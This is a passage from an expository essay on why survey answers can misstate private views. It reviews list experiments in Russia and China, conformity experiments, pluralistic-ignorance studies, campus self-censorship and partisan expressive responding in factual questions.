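| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
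| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The gaps for Castro and Brezhnev in 2021 were about as large as Putin's. Artificial deflation is a simpler explanation for this than fear. People may undercount more on longer lists, which would make support for whoever is added look too low. For fear to explain all the gaps, Russians would have to be afraid of admitting that they did not support Castro, and much more afraid than in 2015.

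Answers about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities arrested in January 2021, also fit this explanation. The lists gave estimates of 15% to 23% support, and the direct questions gave 20% to 22%. Because supporting Navalny was risky, the lists should have given higher estimates than the direct questions. If the lists underestimated his support as they did Castro's, then some people hid their support when asked directly, and both methods underestimated it by similar amounts.

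Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not rule out some misreporting. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives one estimate of that misreporting, which is 7 points for June 2022. The margin of error is about 12 points if the two gaps are independent, so the data are consistent with no hidden opposition or with quite a lot of it. The subtraction also assumes that lists deflate support for both men equally, which may be wrong.

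### Reading the Chinese estimates again

The article on the 2020 Chinese surveys describes its list estimates as upper bounds on support for the government, because people worried about online surveillance may hide their views even in a list experiment. Artificial deflation, however, would lower the estimates, so support could be higher than they indicate. The article does not mention any placebo lists.

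Their lists also had a format that performed badly in Russia. The Chinese surveys used statements rather than names, both for the sensitive items and for the three ordinary items in each control list. In June 2022, Frye and colleagues tried lists of this kind alongside their usual lists of politicians. The gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, about as large as the gaps in China. However, the Russian interviews were face to face, while the Chinese surveys were online. Frye and colleagues cite another study in which a similar list, used with online samples in Russia, made support for Putin look too high. Without placebo lists from China, it is hard to know how far to adjust the Chinese figures, or even in which direction.

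Random answering is a less likely explanation, since about 60% of respondents would have had to answer randomly to turn true support of 94% into an estimate of 67%. Excluding respondents who seemed inattentive also produced much the same results.

Artificial deflation is less likely to explain the estimate that fear keeps nearly 40% from protesting, because it would have made that estimate too low. Comparisons between similar lists are also safer. Nicholson and Huang used the same four comparison items for the central and local governments, so artificial deflation should have affected both about equally. The larger gap for the central government suggests that people were more guarded about it, but the list estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

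In the 2020 surveys, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but about 20 points less likely to support him in the list experiments. Undercounting that affected both groups equally would not produce this reversal, so minorities, who face more repression, probably hid more of their opposition. The size of the difference is less certain because the samples probably included few minority respondents.

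## Conforming to what others seem to think

People also misstate their views when honesty would cause no more than an awkward moment. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed this with a task almost anyone could do. He seated a student among six to eight other people and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The others were confederates working for Asch, and in certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The student answered next to last, after hearing nearly all of them.

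Asch's 123 participants gave the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials where the group was wrong. About a quarter never followed the group, and some almost always did. Conforming answers fell by about two thirds in a variation where participants wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud, so most of the conformity depended on others hearing the answer. The rest may reflect real doubt, since someone who hears seven people agree has some reason to question their own eyesight.

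### Paying for the right line

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern. They offered about half the students, chosen at random, one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of the ten trials. Unpaid students followed the confederates in 33% of those six trials, close to Asch's figure. Paid students did so in 25%, so payment reduced conformity by about a quarter.

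The students who still conformed may have known the right answer. Someone who is 95% sure of what they see can expect to gain only 90 centimes by contradicting the group, and may value fitting in more than that. But payment would not stop someone from conforming if they had come to trust the group, because they would expect to lose money by contradicting it.

When a task is hard, payment can increase conformity. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Money halved the conformity rate when the task was easy but raised it when the task was difficult. In another experiment, people answering trivia questions online could see the most popular answer to each, and they chose it more often when they could earn money for being right. People who are unsure may treat the majority view as evidence,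 and money gives them more reason to use it.

After judging the lines, the Bern students answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics in front of the same confederates. Franzen and Mader randomly varied whether the confederates all said yes or all said no to each question.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Students saying yes when the group said yes | Students saying yes when the group said no |
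|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%. It compares students whom confederates pushed in opposite directions, and no students answered without pressure, so it doesn't mean that 38% of students abandoned their opinions under pressure from one group. If pressure in each direction had the same effect, each group of confederates moved the answers by about 19 points.

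In 1955, the psychologist Richard Crutchfield did include people who answered alone. Only 19% of them agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those under group pressure. The two groups were small, with 40 and 50 people. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so embarrassment is a less likely explanation than in Bern. Some may have had no firm opinion and sincerely adopted the one that seemed common.

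### How a group misreads itself

Asch hired people to pretend to agree, but in everyday life a group can give the same impression of agreement without anyone organising it. One person hides a view because they expect the others to disapprove. The others take this silence for agreement and hide their own doubts, which reinforces the first person's impression. The result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think.

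Student drinking is a well-known example. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported studies in which they asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves. If they were honest about their own comfort, they must have been wrong about the average. A student at a party can see other people drinking and laughing, but can't see that some of them are also uneasy.

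Misjudging what others think can eventually change people's private attitudes. When Prentice and Miller followed students over a semester, the men's attitudes moved toward what they mistakenly believed was the norm, but the women's did not.

Whether a group stays mistaken depends partly on how precisely its members can express themselves. Suppose everyone privately rates heavy drinking at 20 out of 100 but believes the norm is 80. With pressure of λ = 1.5, the earlier formula, s = (b + λn)/(1 + λ), predicts that they will say 56. If they then believe one another's statements, they will think the norm is 56 and say about 42, then 33, and the mistake will gradually disappear. But if they can only choose between 20 and 80, such as going home or joining in, they will all choose 80. Everyone then sees what they expected, and the mistake can last indefinitely.

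Correcting the mistake should then change what people do, unless they would still hold back because whoever switches first loses out. This kept one of Duffy and Lafky's groups from switching.

### Saudi men and women's work

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. In October 2017, the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others.

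In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three quarters guessed too low.

The researchers showed half the men, chosen at random, how their session had actually answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would tell her about job openings outside the home. Among men who had not seen the results, 23% chose the service. Seeing the results raised this by 9 percentage points.

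The increase came from the men who had guessed too low. Correcting their mistake raised their sign-up rate from 21% to about 33%, roughly the same rate as the other men. Of those other men, 31% signed up without the information, and receiving it made no difference. This supports the idea that the men who guessed too low had held back because of what they thought their neighbours believed.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Among those who had not seen the results, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. Among those who had seen the results, the figures were 16% and 6%. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work. The researchers also relied on what the husbands told them, and about a quarter of the original participants are missing from this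 analysis.

The men may have said they supported women's work only to please the researchers, in which case their low guesses about others could have been closer to the truth. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. Asked directly, 82% supported women working outside the home, and a list experiment put the figure at 80%. The list estimate is less precise, but it does not suggest that many men were pretending. In this survey, 92% of the men underestimated other men's support, perhaps because they were guessing about strangers.

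The information might also have changed the men's own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again. But the effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who already supported women working, so opponents changing their minds cannot explain most of it.

Even after seeing the results, about two thirds of the men took the gift card. Many could sincerely think that women should be allowed to work and still not want a job for their own wife, or not know whether she wanted one. So the gap between 87% agreement and 23% sign-ups doesn't measure how many men were hiding their wishes.

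A lack of conversation may help the mistake persist. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who rarely discussed it misjudged other men's views badly, while those who often did made only small errors. Talking may have corrected their impressions, but men with open-minded friends may also find the subject easier to raise.

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the effect on women directly. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women, chosen at random, first heard that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do it from 15% to 26%.

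### When the hidden view is intolerant

Social pressure can also keep people from expressing hostility to a minority, and learning that others share their view can remove this restraint. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied whether Donald Trump's success in the 2016 US presidential election made people more willing to express anti-immigrant views in public.

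The researchers began with the donation experiment from Fiorin's dissertation, which they ran online in the weeks around the election. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change*, the pre-election participants lived in states where Trump seemed almost certain to win. Before the election, people were less willing to authorise the anti-immigration donation if they were being observed. This effect disappeared when the researchers gave them information that made Trump seem more popular, and it also disappeared after he won.

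A comparison before and after an election can pick up other changes, so in 2018 the researchers ran a larger experiment that did not depend on timing. They recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area, where Hillary Clinton had won the central county and Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. They truthfully told half the participants about Clinton's win and the other half about Trump's.

The researchers then offered each person $1 to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce immigration. They quoted its founder as saying that European-American society needs a European-American majority to survive. Half of each group expected their decision to stay anonymous, and the other half received hints that the researchers would publish it online with their name.

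Among people who had heard about Clinton's win, 30% authorised the donation in private but only 20% did so in public. Among those who had heard about Trump's win, 31% did so in private and 33% in public. The news made people more willing to let others see their choice. It probably did not make them more hostile to immigrants, because it made no clear difference to private donations.

Participants who heard about Trump's win also thought anti-immigrant views were more common in Pittsburgh. On average they guessed that 50% of local voters agreed with the founder's statement, compared with 43% among those who heard about Clinton's win. Participants guessed after deciding whether to donate, so some may have guessed high to justify donating.

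Bursztyn and colleagues treat the donation as a xenophobic act because they assume tolerant people would refuse it even when offered a dollar. Some participants may just have wanted the money. If they turned the money down in public to avoid looking greedy or prejudiced, the 10-point gap includes people who had no hostile view to hide.

The Pittsburgh experiment also had no group that heard nothing about the election, so hearing about Trump's win could have removed a stigma, or hearing about Clinton's win could have created one. The 2016 results favour the first explanation, because people were already hiding their donations before the researchers told them anything. Both experiments show that perceived opinion affects behaviour. They do not establish that people had misjudged their neighbours, or how common such pluralistic ignorance about immigration was, because the researchers did not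 measure what the neighbours privately thought.

In a further experiment on how other people judge the donors, the researchers gave 1,830 Democrats $2 each to divide with someone who had authorised the donation. The Democrats gave more if the donor had done so publicly in an area that Trump had won. This suggests they allowed that the donor might only have been going along with the neighbours.

### What students say in front of other students

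On US campuses, the pressure people most often complain about is to sound more progressive. Braghieri measured this pressure by comparing private and public answers. In the 2021 draft of the study, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on topics such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns, trigger warnings, cultural appropriation and reparations for slavery.

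On average across these topics, public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that other students had said was more acceptable on campus, a clear but modest shift. If private answers follow a bell curve, this would put the average public answer at about the 59th percentile of the private ones. Students who answered publicly were also more likely to write that disrupting a controversial speaker's lecture was acceptable, and less likely to mention free speech.

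Moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals. The gap between their views and liberals' views was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Anyone relying on the public answers would therefore underestimate how much students disagreed.

Public statements become less informative when some students exaggerate more than others, because a listener can't tell a sincere eight from a six raised to an eight. If every student added exactly two points in public, a listener who knew this could subtract two and recover the private answer.

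Braghieri measured this loss by checking how much the students' answers revealed about other things he knew about them. These included demographic characteristics and decisions involving real money, such as the donation to Athlete Ally. He used mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a statement S and a characteristic T it is

I(S; T) = Σ p(s, t) log₂[p(s, t) / (p(s)p(t))]

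The sum covers every combination of statement and characteristic. The result is zero if the two are unrelated. If T is equally likely to be yes or no, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the statement reveals T completely.

Suppose that half of all students donate. In private, 80% of donors and 20% of non-donors agree with some statement, so a student's answer provides about 0.28 bits of information about whether they donate. In public, 80% of donors still agree, but so do 30% of non-donors, because some of them hide their disagreement. An answer now provides about 0.19 bits, a loss of 31%, even though only 5% of all students changed their answer.

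The 30% to 50% loss in Braghieri's published results (25% to 50% in the 2021 draft) therefore does not mean that the same share of students were lying. The loss also depends on which characteristics he chose. Private answers might predict a donation better than public ones do and still differ from what students really think.

Braghieri then showed other students the public answers and paid them for accurate estimates of the private ones. They estimated the average shift fairly well, which suggests that students were not badly mistaken about overall opinion on campus. But most did not realise that political ideology mattered most in how much someone shifted, and many wrongly expected white students and men to shift more than others. They also greatly overestimated how much public agreement with certain statements revealed about a student's politics. A conservative who voiced a progressive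 view to keep the peace could therefore be mistaken for a liberal and make other conservatives feel more alone.

### The claim that 88% of students pretend

In August 2025, Kevin Waldman and Forest Romm, clinical psychology researchers at a group called psychFORM, published a much more dramatic figure in an opinion article in The Hill, *Performative virtue-signaling has become a threat to higher ed*. They had interviewed 1,452 undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan between 2023 and 2025, and 88% said yes when asked whether they had "ever pretended to hold more progressive views" than they truly endorsed, to succeed socially or academically.

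The word "ever" makes this figure hard to interpret. If each student had a 3.5% chance of pretending in any given week, independently of other weeks, 88% would have done so at least once after 60 weeks of teaching, even though more than 96% would not have pretended in a typical week. A student who once nodded along at dinner and one who hides their politics every day could give the same answer.

Later accounts often dropped this qualification. KSL's *Do college students misrepresent their political views?* summarised the finding as 88% of college students misrepresenting their views to fit in, though the finding came from two selective universities.

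Waldman and Romm's article gives the number of students, the universities, the years and the wording of the main question, but not how they recruited students or how many declined to take part. This omission could matter a great deal, because students who feel pressure to conform may be especially willing to talk about it. A summary of psychFORM's research, The Good Oil's *Survey finds widespread self-censorship at Northwestern and Michigan* (2026), says that students completed anonymous surveys in person and that the researchers paired each question with an opposite version to check for consistency. The paired questions would help detect people who agree with everything, but could not correct for an unrepresentative sample. The summary does not cover recruitment either.

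Accounts differ on some details. Waldman and Romm write that 77% of students disagreed with letting gender identity override biological sex in areas such as sport and healthcare, "but would never voice that disagreement aloud". Nightingale writes in *88% of college students pretend to hold progressive views* that 91% of those who disagreed would not say so publicly, which is about 70% of all students. The article also divides students by their views on gender into groups of 87%, 9% and 7%, which add up to 103%, possibly because the groups overlap. Neither discrepancy is large enough to reduce the 88% who pretended to hold progressive views to a small share.

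Waldman and Romm also report that 78% of students censored themselves about gender identity. Keeping quiet is different from claiming to hold a view one rejects, and students may not all distinguish the two in the same way. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation that surveys US students, addresses this by defining self-censorship in its survey as holding back views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. A student who stays silent out of boredom or politeness should therefore answer no.

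The 88% figure and Braghieri's experiment are compatible, because many students could have pretended at some point even if an audience shifts the average answer only modestly. Waldman and Romm relied on students' own accounts of their past behaviour and had no comparison group. Braghieri assigned students at random, so his experiment is much better evidence that an audience changes what students say, and it also measures how much.

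## Party loyalty in answers to factual questions

In surveys, Americans disagree about facts as well as policies. Supporters of the president's party usually rate the economy more highly than opponents do, and the two sides switch positions when the other party takes the presidency. Political scientists use the term expressive responding for survey answers that are more partisan than the respondent's underlying perceptions, whatever the cause. If expressive responding accounts for much of the disagreement, Democrats and Republicans see the world more similarly than polls suggest.

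### Why someone might say that unemployment rose

Suppose Tom, a Republican who thinks Joe Biden is a poor president, takes a survey in 2024 that asks whether unemployment has risen or fallen since Biden took office. Unemployment has fallen, but Tom says it has risen.

Tom may know that it fell but give a wrong answer because he wants to say something bad about Biden. Researchers call this misreporting, or cheerleading when the motive is partisan. He may enjoy criticising Biden, or he may suspect that the survey is really about Biden and not want his answer to count in the president's favour.

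Tom may also never have learned the figure. If his dislike of Biden leads him to remember only the layoffs at his cousin's firm, he may sincerely conclude that unemployment has risen, a congenial inference.

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, suggest a more innocent explanation. Tom may have nothing to go on except his opinion that Democrats manage the economy badly. If he is trying to be accurate, "risen" is his best guess, and he is neither lying nor protecting his party. Or the news he follows may have led him to believe for years that unemployment was rising, in which case his answer adds no partisan bias to what he already believes.

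If Tom is misreporting, he has the right information and can use it when he votes. If he is making a congenial inference, he may reach the same wrong conclusion whenever he thinks about the economy. In both cases, his answer understates how much good news he has noticed.

### The first payment experiments

Early evidence that partisan answers don't always reflect settled beliefs came from experiments that offered randomly chosen respondents money for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran one during the 2008 presidential campaign. They asked 419 Democrats and Republicans about matters such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, and scored each answer from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, they were 11.8% of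 the scale apart on average. In the paid group, each correct answer earned an entry, worth about 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. That group's gap was 5.3% of the scale, or 55% smaller. Selecting questions by the size of the unpaid gap may have slightly exaggerated the reduction.

In 2012, a repeat of the experiment had 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk answer by moving a slider. The gap between the parties' answers was 14.5% among people who received a flat bonus and 5.8% among those who received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, a reduction of 60%. For a question about how much unemployment changed under Bush, a reduction of that size would narrow the gap from 0.9 percentage points to 0.4.

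Because paying for correct answers does little to change the answers of people who are unsure, Bullock and colleagues also paid a third group a smaller amount for saying "don't know". The partisan gap in this group was 2.8%, 80% smaller than in the unpaid group, and about 48% of the group's answers were "don't know".

The popularity of "don't know" suggests that people knew very little. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had a one in five chance of being right. For some people, "don't know" paid a fifth as much as a correct answer, the same as a blind guess would earn on average. Anyone who could rule out part of the scale would have earned more on average by guessing, yet 46% of these people's answers were "don't know". Some may have preferred a certain payment or wanted to save effort. But when the researchers offered "don't know" without paying for it, people chose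 it only 15% of the time, according to Bullock and Lenz.

The 80% figure can mislead because the researchers gave every "don't know" the same neutral score, regardless of party. If a random 48% of the answers in the pay-for-correct group became neutral, the gap would fall from 5.8% to 3.0%, almost exactly as it did. So the extra reduction shows that many partisans were unsure, but not that they had been lying. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, point out that some of them might have given a sincere best guess if they had not answered "don't know".

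The political scientists Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found a similar effect in two studies that paid $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy. They measured bias as the rate of errors favouring the respondent's own party minus the rate favouring the other party. Payment reduced it from 12% to 6% on average. In their second study, simply asking people to be accurate reduced it from 9.9% to 3.4%, slightly more than payment did. If a request was enough to stop people misreporting, misreporting can't have mattered much to them, though the request may also have made them think harder. Neither payment nor the request reduced bias when the questions mentioned that Bush was president.

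If a partisan knows that unemployment fell but says it rose, paying him for a correct answer should make his answer more accurate as well as less partisan. But Malka and Adelman note that payment did not make answers more accurate in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, and did so in only one of the two studies by Prior, Sood and Khanna. Many partisans were therefore probably not withholding a right answer they knew.

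Bullock and Lenz doubt that much of the effect of payment came from people changing their answers to match what they thought the researchers believed. If respondents assumed that the researchers were liberal, payment should have had more effect when the correct answer favoured the Democrats, but the effect was larger when it favoured the Republicans.

### Answers that contradict plain evidence

Misreporting is easier to identify when people have nothing to remember or work out. In early 2017, Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds, labelled only A and B, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. The figures were 15% for Trump voters and 2% for Clinton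 voters.

Carelessness may explain the Democrats' errors, and it should be about as common among Republicans. Allowing for it leaves about 11% of Republicans who probably gave an answer they could see was false. The share could be higher among those who recognised the photographs, since people who didn't had no reason to misreport. Even so, about 85% of Republicans chose the larger crowd.

Voting records provide similar evidence. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans who had usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. The pattern also appeared among those who had voted the same way in four elections in a row, which makes misremembering a less likely explanation.

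A less clear example comes from October 2012, when the government announced a large fall in unemployment a month before the presidential election. Republicans then became more likely to say that unemployment had risen. Bullock and Lenz think these Republicans were probably misreporting their beliefs, though some may have sincerely distrusted a figure so convenient for President Obama.

### What 44 studies show together

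A reanalysis published in 2026 pooled the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Across 242 questions, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by about 19% of the response scale under ordinary survey conditions. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding cut this gap by 4.7 points, or a quarter, to about 14%. The gap shrank in 39 of the 48 comparisons, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 20. Allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the reduction in a particular study could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 11 points.

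| Technique | Reduction in the partisan gap |
|---|---|
| Paying for correct answers | About 6 points, or a third of the gap |
| Asking people to be honest or accurate | About 2 points |
| First asking the question people may want to answer | About 2 points, with consistent evidence in one of five articles |
| List experiments | No clear reduction in any study |
| Photographs and voting records | Clear reductions, but in very few studies |

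Payment may have less of an advantage than the table suggests, because researchers used different techniques on different topics. Three experiments compared payment with a request in the same survey, and payment worked better in only one. Payment's larger effect may also come partly from people looking up answers or guessing what the researcher thinks.

Evidence for expressive responding was strongest on questions about the economy, guns, immigration, recent news and presidential popularity, and weakest on COVID-19, dating preferences and beliefs about who belongs to each party. Few studies covered more than one topic, so differences in the studies' methods or years may partly explain this pattern.

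The parties also mostly agreed about which answers were more plausible, even on questions that researchers had chosen because they expected partisan bias. Across the questions, the average Democratic and Republican answers correlated at 0.81 under ordinary conditions and 0.86 with the treatments. This correlation does not rule out a large gap, since it would be perfect if Republicans always scored exactly 19 points higher.

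The lack of an effect in list experiments is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Bullock and Lenz suggest that some Republicans might claim to think Obama is a Muslim without believing it, while others believe it but admit it only anonymously. A list would reduce agreement in the first group and increase it in the second, so the two effects could cancel out. In one study of this rumour, 44% of Republicans agreed with it when asked directly and an estimated 37% agreed on a list. List estimates are too imprecise for a gap of this size to mean much. Lists also do little to stop people from misreporting for fun, since they can add one to a count as easily as tick a box.

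### Strong partisans and educated partisans

The reanalysis provides little evidence that misreporting and congenial inference are more common among people with strong party loyalties. Both would be expected, since these people have more fun cheering for their side and more reason to remember what suits it. The treatments reduced the gap by 3.2 points among people who only lean toward a party, 4.1 points among weak partisans and 4.9 points among strong partisans, and the difference between leaners and strong partisans could easily be due to chance. Strong partisans also had a larger gap to begin with, 23.4 points compared with 15.5 for weak partisans, so the treatments removed a smaller share of it, 21% compared with 27%.

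The reduction was 5.8 points among people with no more than a high-school education and 4.4 points among those with graduate degrees. One would expect a larger reduction among the more educated, because people can favour their party only if they know which answer makes it look good, and congenial inference may also take some skill at reasoning.

These results don't refute either explanation. If strong partisans enjoy cheering more, a dollar may leave more of their misreporting in place, so strong and weak partisans could show similar reductions even if they misreport by different amounts. A dollar may also be too little to overcome a strong bias in what people recall. Honest guessing fits the results more easily, since even a weak partisan can rely on the idea that their party manages the economy better, and payment might prompt them to think beyond it.

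Some individual studies do show the expected pattern. In the photograph study, the share of Trump voters who chose the smaller crowd exceeded the share of Clinton voters by 25 percentage points among people with a college education and by 9 points among those without one. More educated people were probably more likely to have heard about the dispute, and so to know which answer supported Trump.

Researchers can separate the two explanations more directly by observing how people reach their answers. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose what information to consult before answering questions on disputed topics. If payment made people more even-handed, they should have chosen less partisan information. Payment reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about a third but did not change these choices. This suggests that some unpaid respondents misreported their beliefs,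 although paid respondents might instead have weighed the same information more fairly.

In studies by Khanna and Sood, people looked at data on whether a policy had worked and then said what the data showed. They were told about the payment for correct answers only after they had read the question, so it could still discourage misreporting but had less chance to affect their reasoning. When the data went against people's views, payment increased the share of correct answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points across six comparisons, three of which were statistically significant. So some people, though not very many, had understood the unwelcome data and misreported it.

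### Two conflicting experiments from 2025

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Democrats became much more pessimistic about the economy and Republicans much more optimistic. Two research projects used payment to test whether people meant what they said, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans on Prolific, an online survey platform, to forecast inflation over the next year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024 and 1,017 in late March 2025, about half of whom had taken part before. Everyone was due a second payment a year later. Some would get a fixed $4, and others would get up to $10, depending on how accurate their forecast was.

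In March 2025, among people who were not paid for accuracy, Democrats expected inflation of 14.9% on average and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. The Federal Reserve's forecast was inflation of 2.7%. Among people who were paid for accuracy, Democrats expected inflation of 6.3% on average and Republicans expected prices to fall by 0.6%.

Rholes and Wabitsch summarise the partisan gap with the Wasserstein distance, which compares all the forecasts and not only the averages:

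W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here F(x) is the share of Democrats whose forecast is x or lower, and G(x) is the corresponding share of Republicans. If the two groups are the same size and each is ranked from lowest forecast to highest, W is the average gap between the Democrat and the Republican at each rank. Payment reduced W by 75% in September 2024 and 66% in March 2025, or about 70% overall. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the partisan disagreement is cheap talk, meaning that people make partisan claims because they lose nothing by doing so.

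Dolan (2025) describes a study by Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 people on Prolific to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Some of them, chosen at random, could win $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without this incentive and 0.38 with it, a reduction of 14% that was not statistically significant. The chance to win money led respondents to spend longer on the questions and look up more information, but the reasons they wrote down were no more balanced. Graham concluded that the partisan gap was mostly genuine.

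The topic can't easily explain the difference, since inflation was one of Graham's three statistics. The size of the payment isn't a convincing explanation either. Rholes and Wabitsch offered more, although people had to wait a year for it, and 17 cents had been enough to halve the gap in 2008. The two experiments in the reanalysis that varied the amount found no convincing evidence that larger payments work better. The form of the payment may matter more. An unsure person has little chance of predicting a figure exactly, so a $2 prize for doing so gives them little reason to change their answer. A payment that depends on how accurate the forecast is gives them a reason to avoid extreme forecasts.

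Graham's survey also came after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs in early April. Binder, Couture and Smit found that consumers thinking about future inflation most often had tariffs and Trump himself in mind. A Democrat who expected tariffs to raise prices would forecast high inflation with or without payment. But this would not explain why payment had such a large effect in September 2024, when Biden was president.

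The choice of statistical measure probably explains more. If ten Republicans and nine of ten Democrats forecast 4%, while the tenth Democrat forecasts 54%, the Wasserstein distance between the parties is 5 points. If payment persuades that one Democrat to say 4%, the distance falls by 100%, even though only one person changed their answer. Rholes and Wabitsch limited the influence of the most extreme forecasts, but their results for March 2025 still depend heavily on the measure.

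| Measure of the partisan gap | Without payment | With payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 16.5 points | 6.9 points | 58% |
| Difference in medians | 3.2 points | 2.0 points | 38% |
| Wasserstein distance | 18.2 points | 6.1 points | 66% |

The median Democrat and the median Republican moved only slightly closer together, so much of the 66% comes from people with extreme forecasts. When Graham recorded only whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, so that extreme answers couldn't affect the result, payment made no difference. The two experiments are therefore compatible if payment mostly makes people moderate their forecasts and rarely changes the direction in which they expect the economy to move.

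Graham's experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If 2,500 partisans were split evenly by party and payment, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 0.08 standard deviations for one question, and probably less for several combined. A 70% reduction would have been 0.31, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.06 Graham found. But a 25% reduction, the average in the reanalysis, would have been only 0.11, which is consistent with Graham's result.

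Even the reduction that Rholes and Wabitsch found may not be misreporting, because they count anything that payment removes as cheap talk. In September 2024, payment also lowered the average forecast among independents, who had no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%. It made people 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number, which Rholes and Wabitsch treat as a sign of more precise beliefs. Some people may therefore have replaced careless guesses with more careful ones.

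Carelessness can't explain everything, though. Payment had the most effect on Republicans when Biden was president and on Democrats when Trump was. This reversal suggests that dislike of the president played a part, but that dislike could have affected either what people said or what came to mind.

### Belief that the 2020 election was stolen

After Trump lost the 2020 election, polls found that most Republicans agreed with the false claim that fraud had decided the result. Some commentators suspected that many were only showing support for Trump. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested this with several methods in four Mechanical Turk surveys.

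When asked directly, 55.0% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only because of fraud, and a list experiment put the figure at 52.7%. The margin of error for this difference is about 10 points, so the list experiment alone can't rule out that as many as 12% of Republicans were misreporting. Asking for honesty made no clear difference to the answers among 1,737 Republicans, and neither did letting people first say that some fraud had occurred or that electing Biden was the wrong decision.

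Graham and Yair let people bet on predictions that followed from the claim of election fraud. They chose this over paying for correct answers about fraud because respondents might not accept the researchers' view of what was correct. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president the day after the January inauguration. When asked to choose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay only if their prediction came true, 20.9% bet on Trump. About a fifth of those who predicted that Trump would stay in office may therefore not have meant it.

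In July 2021, there were rumours that evidence of fraud would return Trump to the presidency by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted this without a bet, and 14.5% of a separate group of Republicans did so when they bet by choosing a ticket for a $500 draw. Among Democrats, who had no partisan reason to predict it, 7.6% did so without a bet, so carelessness may account for perhaps half of the Republican figure.

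The bets were a weaker test than the prizes suggest. More than 1,000 people entered the first and nearly 5,000 the second, so a winning ticket was worth only about 10 cents on average if there was one prize. Anyone who got more than 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from backing Trump could have kept backing him. A person could also sincerely believe that fraud had decided the election and still bet that Trump would not return to office. But the other methods don't have these weaknesses, and none of them revealed much misreporting either.

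Sincere answers can still be uncertain. Among Republicans who said that fraud had decided the election, about half said it "definitely" had and the rest said "probably". Graham and Yair asked them again later, scoring the answers from 0 for "definitely not" to 1 for "definitely". People who had first said "definitely" averaged 0.91, and those who had said "probably" averaged 0.63. The first group's conviction was stable, while many in the second group held something closer to a suspicion.

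### The case that most partisan error is sincere

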